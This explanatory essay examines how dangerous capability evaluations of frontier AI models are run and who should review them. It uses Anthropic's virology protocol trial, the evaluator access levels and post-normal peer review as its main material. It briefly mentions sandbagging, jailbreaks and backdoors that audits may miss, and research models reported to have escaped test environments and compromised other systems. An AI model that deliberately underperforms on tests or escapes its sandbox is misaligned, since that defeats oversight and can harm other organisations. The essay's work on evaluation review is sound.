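# Who should be allowed to scrutinize dangerous capability evaluations

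## What a dangerous capability evaluation is and what a reviewer needs to see

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run these evaluations on their models. Most of the evaluations concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to carry out AI research by itself. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

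Developers mostly run these tests on their own products, and much of the evidence stays inside the company. Governments, customers and the public have an interest in whether the results are right, but letting someone check them is risky because the evidence can include hazardous biological information, trade secrets and the model itself. A reviewer is anyone outside the team that ran an evaluation who checks its design, evidence or conclusion. Possible reviewers include state institutes, independent organisations, academics, and representatives of the people who would bear the harm. How much each of them should see depends on what material an evaluation involves, and following one evaluation from start to finish shows most of it.

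### A virology test from start to finish

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A system card reports a model's tests and safeguards. One of the tests measured how much the model could help biologists write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA.

An evaluation starts with a threat model, a statement of who might do what harm and by which route. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, an evaluation should name the harmful outcome, the actor, the resources that actor already has, and the bottleneck that the model would ease. Anthropic's CB-1 threat model covers known weapons and people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its CB-2 threat model covers novel weapons far worse than any in the past. The protocol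 trial belonged to CB-1, but its participants were PhD-level biologists without weapons experience. A reviewer could catch that mismatch. The trial may overstate what a beginner could achieve, because a trained biologist spots mistakes that a beginner would copy. But it may also understate how much the model would help a beginner, because several of the experts who probed the same model in another exercise found that it helped most where the user knew least.

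A reviewer also needs to see the test tasks. Testers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a safer substitute, and the reviewer should check whether results on the substitute track results on the real task. The biologists in Anthropic's trial wrote a document and did no laboratory work, and Anthropic stresses that there is a large gap between even a perfect protocol and its execution. CSIS reports two results that illustrate the gap. In one study, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, and the odds that a protocol was feasible were 4.7 times as high for those who had a frontier model as for those who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to completion of a multi-stage procedure.

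Question sets are even further from laboratory work, and developers rely on them heavily. In the model cards Epoch AI reviewed for *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The best known set, the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on it, against an expert average of 22.1%. Beating the experts no longer distinguishes a model, since an unrelated model scored 52% according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and only tied for third place among 13.

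Then the testers try to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. An ordinary commercial model refuses many questions about dangerous viruses, which hides what it can do. Anthropic therefore gave participants a helpful-only model, which has its refusals removed, along with search and research tools and 16 hours to work. It also had the model attempt the task alone, as an agent, five times. Because trials with human participants take so long, the testers used an earlier snapshot of the model and relied on automated tests to argue that the later one was no more dangerous.

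This error is called under-elicitation, and it can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With better scaffolding (the software and tools around a model), it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% over several. Removing refusals does not always work either. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. The company thought its conclusions stood, with modestly reduced confidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, raised a related doubt about a sequence-design task, estimating that the human specialists Anthropic compared with the model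 had two to ten times the model's resources.

Graders marked each protocol against a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure gates, any one of which would guarantee that the procedure failed. The twelve participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, the ten with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6, and the solo agent runs averaged 4.0. Ten people in an earlier trial did better than the Opus 4.6 group, averaging 5.6, despite using a still older model, Opus 4.5. They had four days to complete their 16 hours, while the later groups had three, so the difference may be due to the extra day or to chance.

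With groups this small, luck could plausibly explain a result, and an inadequate sample size is the easiest error for a reviewer to catch. The control group, which had the internet and no model, contained six people. By the usual approximation, a comparison of twelve people with six has a 95% chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference is very large, at about (1.96 + 1.64) × √(1/12 + 1/6) ≈ 1.8 standard deviations. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the control group, so the small sample did not prevent the trial from detecting a difference. It would have mattered if the trial had found no significant difference and someone had concluded that the model was safe.

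Anthropic would have called the result notable if participants with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, a tenth of the possible 18. They averaged 4.3, far too many to meet that threshold. But the average may be the wrong measure, because an attacker needs only one good protocol, and the best one in the trial had two critical failures, close to the threshold. Still, the threshold is more cautious than it looks, since a protocol with even one critical failure does not work.

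Thresholds can also change. In April 2026, CB-2 covered any model able to "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. Anthropic conceded at the time that, on a very literal reading, many models already did so, and said it would probably revise the wording. It later placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". By September, the test was whether a model could functionally substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) openly lists this change among its policy updates, but a reviewer could still ask whether models below the new threshold would also have been below the old one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the next model, Mythos 5.2, did not reach CB-2, but complained that outsiders could not tell what higher number would have reached it.

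The last step is the decision, and for Mythos Preview the evidence was mixed. The protocol trial fell short of its threshold, but the model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two automated virology tasks with a threshold of 0.80. Anthropic's specialists wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The company said that it was hard to be confident whether the model passed CB-1, applied strong safeguards anyway, and put the remaining risk at "very low but not negligible". It did not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a different approach for a later generation. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. At this step, a reviewer checks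 whether the conclusion follows from the conflicting scores and whether the safeguards are as effective as the developer assumes.

### Why a false negative costs more than a false alarm

A false negative occurs when an evaluation fails to detect a dangerous ability that the model has. The opposite mistake, a false alarm, also does harm, because the developer delays a release or its safeguards refuse virologists' legitimate questions. But customers complain about these problems, and the developer can rerun the test and loosen the safeguards. After a false negative, the developer releases the model with weak protections, and the first sign of the mistake may be an attack. If the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, it cannot undo the release.

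False negatives are also harder to rule out. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but failing may only reflect poor testing. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue that tests set a lower bound on ability and that current methods cannot set an upper bound. They see a partial workaround for misuse by humans, because evaluators then need only find what an attacker could find. Evaluators can hope to do that if they have tools that attackers lack, such as a helpful-only model, but they lose this advantage if someone steals the weights.

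*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the ratio U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it), so U = 1 means the model gives no help. If people without the model score zero, the ratio becomes infinite, and the paper recommends the highest scrutiny because the model has enabled people to do something they could not do without it. Behavioural scientists usually guard hardest against false alarms, but Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to guard hardest against missing real effects. They recommend that a trial have enough participants to detect the smallest worrying effect (their example is U ≥ 5) with at least 95% probability. A developer that wants to report "no effect" should have to show that the effect lies within limits fixed beforehand. By their account, the existing studies from Anthropic, OpenAI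 and Meta suffer from small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods.

How much a false negative matters depends on how the developer acts when it is unsure. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as if they had CB-1 abilities, so a false negative from the protocol trial would change little. A false negative at CB-2 would change more, and the evidence there is thinner. The September 2026 judgement on Mythos 5.1 rested largely on a panel that may have had fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemistry. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much the model helped, two of the chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

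### Testing, reviewing and deciding

Running a test, checking someone else's test and deciding what to do about the result are different jobs, but the phrase "external evaluation" tends to obscure the differences. A group running a test needs the model, suitable tasks and often human participants. A group checking a test mainly needs the test's records. Whoever decides about release needs the authority to do so and a view on how much risk is acceptable for which benefits.

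Outsiders did some of the testing in the virology case, where SecureBio wrote question sets and outside experts probed the model. Their work was not a review, since an expert who spends a day trying to extract dangerous advice doesn't learn whether the control group was large enough. The LessWrong reviewers did a review without testing the model, working from the public system card. They agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably stayed below CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party check of its biology claims, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to assess for other risks.

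A reviewer with non-public material can examine more. METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, received such material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The review covers the February 2026 edition of the report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the risk could still be low. Some reviewers examine even more in embedded assessments, where they work inside the developer with access like an employee's.

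None of these people decided whether to release the model. Finding no error in an evaluation is different from approving the model, though the two are easily confused. Approval includes a judgement about acceptable risk, which expertise in virology does not particularly qualify someone to make. Letting testers decide on release is also a problem, because they know which result would suit the decision.

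### What there is to inspect

| Item | What a reviewer can check with it | How sensitive it is |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and scoring rubrics | Whether the tasks fit the threat model; whether graders reject workable answers or accept useless ones | High in biology, where a rubric of critical steps doubles as advice. Leaked questions also spoil the test for future models |
| Transcripts | Refusals, poor prompting, weak effort by participants, grading mistakes | High: they may contain details of pathogens or ways round safeguards. Redaction removes part of the hazard |
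| Helpful-only model | Whether a different tester can get more out of it | Very high while access lasts, since it will help with harmful requests |
| Weights | Almost anything about the model, without relying on the developer's software | Highest: a thief can copy them, run them anywhere and strip out the safeguards |
| Human baseline data | Group sizes, differences between groups, the statistics | Low for scores without names; higher for the protocols that participants wrote |
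| Internal deliberation | Whether thresholds moved after the results came in, who disagreed, how mixed evidence became one conclusion | Little hazard to the public, but commercially and legally awkward for the developer |

The more hazardous material in this table is not always more useful to a reviewer. A reviewer can find the mismatch between beginners and PhD biologists, the six-person control group, the choice of an average and the reworded threshold from written documents alone. Under-elicitation is the main error that requires access to the model to check, and even there transcripts give strong hints. Baseline data are easy to share and can resolve small discrepancies. For example, Anthropic puts the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test at 22.1%, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* puts it at 21.1%, which could be a slip or a different version of the test. Some of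 this material could be public, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for that purpose.

### Three levels of access

Early debate about outside checks focused on how little of the model the checkers could see. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues criticised audits that relied on black-box access, where an auditor can send prompts and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. Such methods had proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off). Some evaluators have since seen models' written reasoning or had more time, but progress has been uneven.

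Casper also co-wrote *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the most complete attempt to specify what evaluators should get. The paper treats access to the model, information about it, and time separately, then combines them into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. It matches these levels to its interpretation of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

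**AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. Before release, the evaluator can query the model, including its helpful-only version, read its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. The developer supplies the system prompt, a list of dangerous topics in the training data, some detail on safeguards, and its own test results without supporting evidence. This is enough to find obvious weaknesses and to tell a refusal from real inability, though the findings depend heavily on the evaluator's skill at prompting. The developer's secrets stay fairly safe, but the public is still at risk because even this lowest level includes the helpful-only model, which a malicious evaluator could misuse.

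At **AL2**, grey-box access with substantial information, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on data the evaluator chooses, to bring out abilities that prompting misses. The developer describes its test methods in detail, and the evaluator sees log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each next piece of text. If a model answers a short question correctly 1% of the time, an evaluator who samples it 100 times has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of seeing no correct answer, but can read the 1% directly from the log-probabilities. This works less well for a long laboratory protocol, which has countless acceptable wordings. Log-probabilities can also reveal details of the model's architecture, and fine-tuning data and notes on weak filters would help attackers if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues nonetheless judge AL2 "clearly within reach"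 for developers today.

**AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can view and alter the model's activations (its internal states as it runs) and see gradients, the signals used to adjust the weights in training. This offers the best chance of catching sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and of finding abilities that no prompt reveals. The developer also shares full internal reports, transcripts, filter thresholds and a breakdown of the training data. AL3 carries the highest security risk of the three levels, since an evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. The case for AL3 is partly extrapolation, because when the paper appeared in January 2026, the evidence came from open-weight models and external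 evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed one.

How much evaluators can do depends on how much time they have. AL1 and AL2 call for at least 20 business days, the code's figure for most evaluations, and AL3 calls for more. In 2025, external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests but not design new ones or repeat those that failed, and extra documents are of little use if there is no time to read them. Longer reviews may delay a release, and the model can change so much in the meantime that the version tested is effectively a different model from the one released. Longer reviews also take up more of the developer's staff time, since staff must set up secure access, supervise it and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms to reduce that burden.

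Developers can choose which kinds of access to grant from each level. Someone reviewing the virology trial would want the full internal report and the transcripts, which belong to AL3, but could do without activations and gradients. The LessWrong reviewers asked for roughly this much access as a minimum. They wanted an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind a risk determination, put follow-up questions to the developer, and publish a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as a working example.

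## The case for extended peer review, and its critics

Journal editors usually ask other specialists in the field to check a scientific paper before publishing it. This works well when the specialists are independent of the authors and know everything that matters to the result. Reviewers of dangerous capability evaluations often meet neither condition. Many of the people who know most about these evaluations work for frontier developers or under contract to them, and a virologist who can grade a protocol may know little about sample sizes. Extended peer review keeps the specialists but adds experts from other fields and people affected by decisions based on the evaluation.

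The idea belongs to post-normal science, an account of how to use science when ordinary methods cannot settle a question before someone has to act on it. The philosophers of science Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) developed it in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* for environmental problems in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They took the name from Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", the routine puzzle-solving researchers do while they agree on methods and leave values unspoken. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Post-Normal Science*, the article is still the most cited in its journal, *Futures*.

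### Two axes, three zones

Funtowicz and Ravetz place problems on a diagram with systems uncertainty on the horizontal axis and decision stakes on the vertical. Uncertainty is technical at the low end, where measurements are inexact in ways that standard statistics can handle. Further along it is methodological, and people must use judgement to decide whether the methods and data are reliable. At the far end it is epistemological, because nobody knows what the analysis has left out. Decision stakes include the costs, benefits and value commitments of everyone involved, and range from a single simple purpose to conflicting purposes.

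When uncertainty and stakes are both low, the problem belongs to applied science, and specialists and users can check the work together. If either is somewhat higher, the problem calls for professional consultancy, such as the work of surgeons and senior engineers. Two competent safety engineers will produce different hazard analyses of the same plant, so asking for a second opinion is not an insult, and clients have a say in whether the work is good even without technical training. Post-normal science begins where either uncertainty or stakes are high. The paper's main example is coastal cities planning for sea-level rise. Every step in the forecast is uncertain, but rebuilding takes so long that waiting for the facts would be imprudent.

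In the post-normal zone, reviewers judge evidence by its quality, meaning whether it is good enough for its intended use, because nobody can establish the truth in time. Even a true result can fail this test. Funtowicz and Ravetz give the example of an average pollution reading, which may be accurate but hide a brief, damaging peak. The average score in the virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview similarly hid the best protocol.

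For Funtowicz and Ravetz, judging quality means looking at the process, the person and the purpose as well as the product. Specialists in a field mostly judge the process, and they can infer what a research report leaves unsaid. Users can judge whether the product works for them without understanding how researchers made it. Clients judge the person they hired. When purposes are in dispute, the people who hold them have to take part in the assessment. Funtowicz and Ravetz do not dispute the expertise of qualified scientists in their own work, but they question whether that work is good enough when it leaves the laboratory and becomes the basis for policy.

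### What the added reviewers contribute

Experts from other disciplines notice errors that a field's own members have learned to overlook, as behavioural scientists did with uplift studies. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes peer review in mainstream AI as "light-touch", with few rewards for negative results or sharp criticism, which encourages polite deference. It proposes that any major safety claim automatically trigger a review by independent teams that assume the claim is wrong and try to disprove it. Outsiders may find this easier, since they do not depend on the field's members for their next job.

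Affected non-experts contribute what Funtowicz and Ravetz call extended facts, such as anecdotes, informal surveys and knowledge of local conditions. People who live beside an environmental problem notice its symptoms early and have a strong interest in whether official reassurances are sound. Self-interest may bias them, but Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that experts have biases too and are less aware of them.

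The argument from local experience is weaker for AI. Residents near a polluted river have years of observations to offer, but nobody has lived through an epidemic that a language model helped to start. The nearest equivalents are people with experience of one step on the way to harm, such as laboratory technicians who teach beginners and know which mistakes they make, or hospital staff who have kept wards running during a ransomware attack. The wider public has few extended facts to offer about a virology protocol, so its claim to take part rests mainly on its interest in how much risk developers impose on it.

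### Whether capability evaluations fit the theory

Some people have suggested extended peer communities for debates on regulating language models, but no published work seems to apply the theory to dangerous capability evaluations. Its application here therefore needs to be checked against each of the four conditions.

The facts are uncertain. Barnett and Thiergart consider it "extremely likely" that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to draw out a model's full abilities. Even a perfect test would leave a gap because, as CSIS points out, benchmarks usually measure whether a model can perform a task, when what matters is how its performance changes a credible route to harm. Most of this uncertainty is epistemological, since evaluators cannot list abilities they never thought to look for.

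Values are in dispute as well. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) starts from the observation that reasonable people disagree about which reasons bear on a decision, how much each should count, and whether such questions have a single right answer. A vaccine researcher who would use Mythos Preview every day and a transplant patient with a weak immune system could agree on every fact behind Anthropic's risk estimate and still disagree about whether to accept the risk.

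Developers accept that the stakes are high. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, defines these tests by the risks to public safety and security that they are meant to detect.

Urgency is the most doubtful of the four conditions. No one chooses when seas rise, but a developer chooses its release date and can hold a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Some decisions are still urgent, because other developers may soon have similar models and defences take time to build. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that early research on global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and that scientists wanted to prevent harm they could not yet prove was coming. This is a good reason to put safeguards in place before the evidence is complete, but a much weaker reason to release a model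 before reviewers have finished.

Funtowicz and Ravetz's diagram classes a problem as post-normal if either its uncertainty or its stakes are high, so capability evaluations can qualify even if their urgency is in doubt. But many questions within an evaluation belong in the diagram's other zones. Whether someone added up the scores correctly is applied science, which any competent person with the data can settle. Whether PhD biologists are a fair substitute for beginners calls for professional judgement, and experienced reviewers may reasonably differ. The choice of threshold is post-normal. When Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold, it changed how much danger a model could pose before the strictest rules applied. No one proposes deciding the arithmetic by vote, and the more likely mistake is for a developer to treat the choice of threshold as applied science.

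Funtowicz and Ravetz expect many issues to become more manageable as research accumulates. This happened with lead in petrol, although experts' estimates of the danger from dioxin rose and fell for years. Capability evaluations may not become more manageable in this way, because a new model often replaces the old one before specialists have settled what the old one could do. Predicting whether a release will lead to an attack is even harder, because that depends on how attackers and defenders respond.

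### Writing down how good a number is

Funtowicz and Ravetz also devised a notation called NUSAP, which they set out in a 1990 book. It adds four entries to a number: its unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread records technical uncertainty, assessment records methodological uncertainty, and pedigree records how close the number comes to what Funtowicz and Ravetz call the "border with ignorance". The table illustrates the notation using the main result of the Mythos Preview protocol trial. Its ratings are rough judgements that a panel of experts might well change.

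| Entry | What it records | The protocol trial |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The number itself | 4.3 |
| Unit | What the number counts | Critical failures per written protocol, out of a possible 18, averaged over 12 people |
| Spread | How far chance could have moved the number | About 3.0 to 5.6, if the standard deviation was 2 (an assumed value) |
| Assessment | How far to trust the method | Low to moderate: biologists stood in for beginners, documents for laboratory work, and an earlier snapshot for the final model |
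| Pedigree | How the number came about, and how well anyone understands what lies behind it | Low to moderate: the developer set the threshold itself, and the link between a good document and a working virus is poorly understood |

The range in the spread row comes from the usual formula for a small sample, 4.3 ± 2.2 × 2/√12. Anthropic's threshold of 1.8 is well outside it. The range would include 1.8 only if the standard deviation were about 3.9, and since even the best protocol had two failures, that would require a few disastrous protocols. The trial therefore probably didn't miss its threshold by chance.

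The entries for assessment and pedigree are more worrying. If beginners fail in different ways from biologists, or if a protocol with four failures is easy to repair in a laboratory, the number could mislead no matter how many people took part. Funtowicz and Ravetz quote the statistician J. C. Bailar, who found that in many large public problems random variability is "swamped by other kinds of uncertainties". Readers can't see any of these uncertainties if they are given only a score of 4.3 and a threshold of 1.8.

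A pedigree entry would also give developers a place to state their assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that safety cases based on evaluations rest on many assumptions about what testing can show, and that developers should state and defend the important ones. NUSAP's weakness is that a developer could rate its own pedigree generously. The table would be more useful if the developer and an outside reviewer filled it in separately, because any large difference between their entries would show where to look.

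### How far the extension should go

Wider review can find errors and make a decision more legitimate. Legitimacy is the acceptance that a decision deserves because of who took part, how they made it and who has to answer for it. A company may win acceptance through good publicity without deserving it, and a legitimate decision may still be unpopular. Funtowicz and Ravetz base their case on finding errors. They argue from the practical need to control quality and avoid the disasters that follow when people stifle criticism, and say explicitly that their argument does not come from a general wish for more democracy.

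The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans are the best-known critics of open-ended extension. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they accept that official experts often ignore people with relevant knowledge. But they think their colleagues, in solving this "Problem of Legitimacy", created a "Problem of Extension", in which nobody can say where to stop once people without qualifications are included. Technical decisions risk paralysis if left to the widest democratic process, and public opposition if left to experts alone.

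They propose to admit people to technical discussions according to what they can do, whether or not they hold certificates. The expertise can be contributory, which is enough to do the work, or interactional, which is enough to hold an informed conversation with those who do it. By this test, the Cumbrian sheep farmers who understood how fallout from Chernobyl would affect their flocks were experts, while a distinguished physicist has no special standing on questions about sheep. The same rule limits how far review extends to other disciplines. A statistician can join a review of the virology trial to check its sample size, but being a scientist is not enough.

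Everyone else has a right to take part in the political side of the decision, as a citizen or as someone with something to lose. Collins and Evans note that a person can appoint a representative to defend an interest, as people do when they hire a solicitor, but cannot send someone else to exercise a skill on their behalf. Because few people can safely see the evidence from dangerous capability evaluations, the public could exercise its political rights through a small number of trusted representatives. A reviewer included for technical skill still has to see the material in person.

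The line between the technical and political sides is less clean than Collins and Evans suggest. Vaccaro and colleagues gave a fivefold improvement as their example of the smallest effect an uplift trial should be able to detect. Choosing five rather than two is a statistical step that also determines how large an increase in danger the trial is allowed to miss. Funtowicz and Ravetz make a similar point about applied scientists, who usually adopt conventional error rates without reflection, although a society may care a great deal whether it treats a product as safe until proven dangerous. Collins and Evans could answer that the political side should choose the number and the technical side should design the trial around it. That seems right, but it only works if someone consults the political side before the trial begins, and at present developers mostly choose the thresholds themselves.

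The sociologist Arie Rip made a different objection in *Constructing Expertise* (2003). He criticised Collins and Evans for starting from core-sets, the small groups of researchers who work directly on a disputed question. The objection is especially strong for frontier AI, where the core-set consists largely of developers' staff and the few outsiders they give access before release. If expertise depends on experience with unreleased models, developers can control who becomes an expert. Admission to review should instead depend on experience with the relevant methods, such as running trials or teaching laboratory work, which people can acquire without a developer's permission.

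In a later summary, Collins and Evans say their argument can be used against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts. Their division of labour requires anyone who disputes a technical finding to know something about it, but does not require reviewers to trust a developer's specialists.

### Vague membership and capture

Funtowicz and Ravetz define the extended peer community as everyone with a stake in the dialogue on an issue. That might mean a few thousand households for a leaking chemical plant, but it means everybody for a virus that could spread worldwide. Collins and Evans object that the theory offers no obvious way to decide who belongs. Following the sociologist Steven Yearley, they add that people will also argue about whether a given problem is post-normal. A developer that wants a narrow review has an incentive to call its evaluation applied science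 rather than post-normal science.

Organisers already have methods for keeping the group manageable. EnvJustice's *post normal science* (2013) mentions citizens' juries, focus groups and consensus conferences, each of which involves a limited number of people. But these methods do not determine what participants may see or how much weight their conclusions carry. Rip, quoted by Collins and Evans, gives a more useful rule, that participants earn a place by making specific claims about the issue. Under this rule, different parts of an evaluation can have different reviewers. A hospital network manager, for example, might make specific claims about whether the simulated network in a cyber test resembles a real one, but not about the model's chemistry scores.

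Wider participation also gives interested parties more chances to steer the outcome. Collins and Evans describe conferences on energy in the Netherlands and Austria that pro-nuclear groups dominated so thoroughly that the public they hoped to persuade stayed away. In the United States, opponents of the herbicide 2,4,5-T refused to attend a second conference because they felt co-opted by the first. Similarly, in AI, a developer could fill a panel with satisfied customers, a competitor could join one to learn about a rival's product, and a campaign group could decide in advance to reject any evidence of safety.

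Funtowicz and Ravetz saw this danger and asked whether people who treat scientists as "hired guns" are legitimate peers. They replied that science has always included partisans, and that a shared commitment to integrity has kept up its standards anyway. This is not very reassuring when the participants come from different professions, or from none, and share no such commitment.

A more persuasive argument is that narrow review is open to capture too, especially if the developer chooses the reviewers. The harm captured reviewers can do also depends on their powers. A biased panel can do great damage if it can approve a model, but if it can only raise objections that the specialists must answer in writing, it will mainly waste time, although a determined opponent could waste a lot of it. It should therefore be easier for affected groups to get the power to object than the power to approve.

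### Evidence that reviewers cannot safely see

Extended peer review assumes that the added reviewers can see the evidence. Funtowicz and Ravetz observe that applied research is often "corporate know-how" that belongs to a business or a state agency, and that a dispute over confidentiality can turn a simple technical matter into a post-normal one. Journalists, lawyers and pressure groups then join the peer community and demand a right to know. Funtowicz and Ravetz even count official information "published by unofficial means", which includes leaks, among the extended facts that citizens bring.

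In the cases they had in mind, secrecy mainly protects the owner of the information, and the public loses little or nothing when it comes out. A resident can read a factory's emissions data without making the air dirtier, but someone who reads the virology trial's scoring rubric gets advice on making a virus. This is an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information, so a review can add to the danger it is supposed to reduce.

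Proposals from within AI research have the same problem. Besides independent teams, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends "extreme transparency", including the immediate release of datasets and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. This would make most research much easier to replicate, but publishing the checkpoint of a helpful-only model with strong virology skills would give attackers the capability that the evaluation was meant to assess.

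Keeping everything inside the company also has drawbacks. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (August 2026), the security researcher Thorsten Holz discussed several cases in which research models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He gave the companies credit for reporting the incidents, but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Secrecy can also make results seem more certain than they are. Collins and Evans observe that people at a distance from research are often more certain of it than the researchers, because they hear only simplified accounts. Someone who reads a published summary of an evaluation is in the same position.

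Extended review of dangerous capability evaluations cannot give everyone with a stake access to all the evidence, because some of it is hazardous and has to be restricted to a few reviewers. Non-specialists can still question a test's purpose, threshold and sample size without seeing that material. But a developer may withhold a document because it would help an attacker or because it would embarrass the company, and people who have not seen it cannot tell which. Someone independent of the developer therefore has to read the withheld material, at least to check whether it is dangerous.

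## What more reviewers could leak, and how to weigh that risk

A developer that refuses to show a reviewer something may be protecting the model itself, test questions that stop working once people know them, trade secrets, or knowledge that would help an attacker. The public clearly benefits from keeping the model, the test questions and the dangerous knowledge secret. Trade secrets mainly benefit the company that owns them, so they are a weaker reason to keep a reviewer out.

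### What secrecy protects

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed many ways true information can do harm, and three matter most here. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. Attackers have many ways to do harm and must work out which are the most promising, so public discussion of society's worst weaknesses helps them choose.

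A review of a dangerous capability evaluation can create all three kinds of hazard. The scoring rubric from Anthropic's virology trial is a data hazard. A statement that a model can now complete some weapons-related task unaided would be an idea hazard. A reviewer who mentions that a model helped most at one stage creates an attention hazard, even without giving technical detail. Editors can remove data from a review fairly easily, but attention hazards are often in the conclusions, which readers need most.

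Hiding information carries risks too. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them infers that the information is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Evaluations also produce hazardous information that did not exist before. Bostrom makes this point about military research, whose results enemies can steal. The virology trial produced a set of protocols with their critical failures marked.

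Leaking a model is more dangerous than leaking a document, because a document contains a fixed amount of information while a helpful-only model can answer new questions for as long as someone can use it. A developer can end an evaluator's access to a model on the developer's servers at any time, but it cannot recall stolen weights.

Leaked test questions do less damage. Once a question circulates, it can end up in training data, and a high score on it no longer shows real ability. That would usually cause a false alarm, but a leak could also cause a false negative if a developer trained its model to refuse those particular questions. Testers can write new questions, although good ones take experts a long time.

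Trade secrets include a model's architecture and training methods. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Most of the loss from such a leak falls on the company whose secret got out, though the public also has some interest in preventing it, because companies invest less in research if rivals can copy it, and a leaked training method might help a careless developer catch up.

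Evaluators do not necessarily rank secrets by their danger to the public. METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories by sensitivity. The most sensitive category contains business information such as architectures, release dates and internal incidents, while access to models without their usual safeguards is one category lower. A ranking by danger to the public would put that access well above a release date. METR says that its scheme is simplified, and the scheme makes sense for an organisation that depends on developers' trust.

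### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced a similar problem in 2011, when two research teams wanted to publish experiments on H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 rarely spreads between people but is often fatal. By May 2012, the World Health Organization had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths (Gottron and Shea, 2012, *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*). Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily among humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam, both funded by the US government, showed that altered versions could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Kawaoka sent his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier sent his to *Science*.

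The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both papers. Its members had security clearance but no power to stop publication. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that in December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals leave out key parts. According to an official statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the journals would publish the general conclusions but omit the "methodological and other details that could enable replication". The government would set up a secure system to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as scientists tracking the virus.

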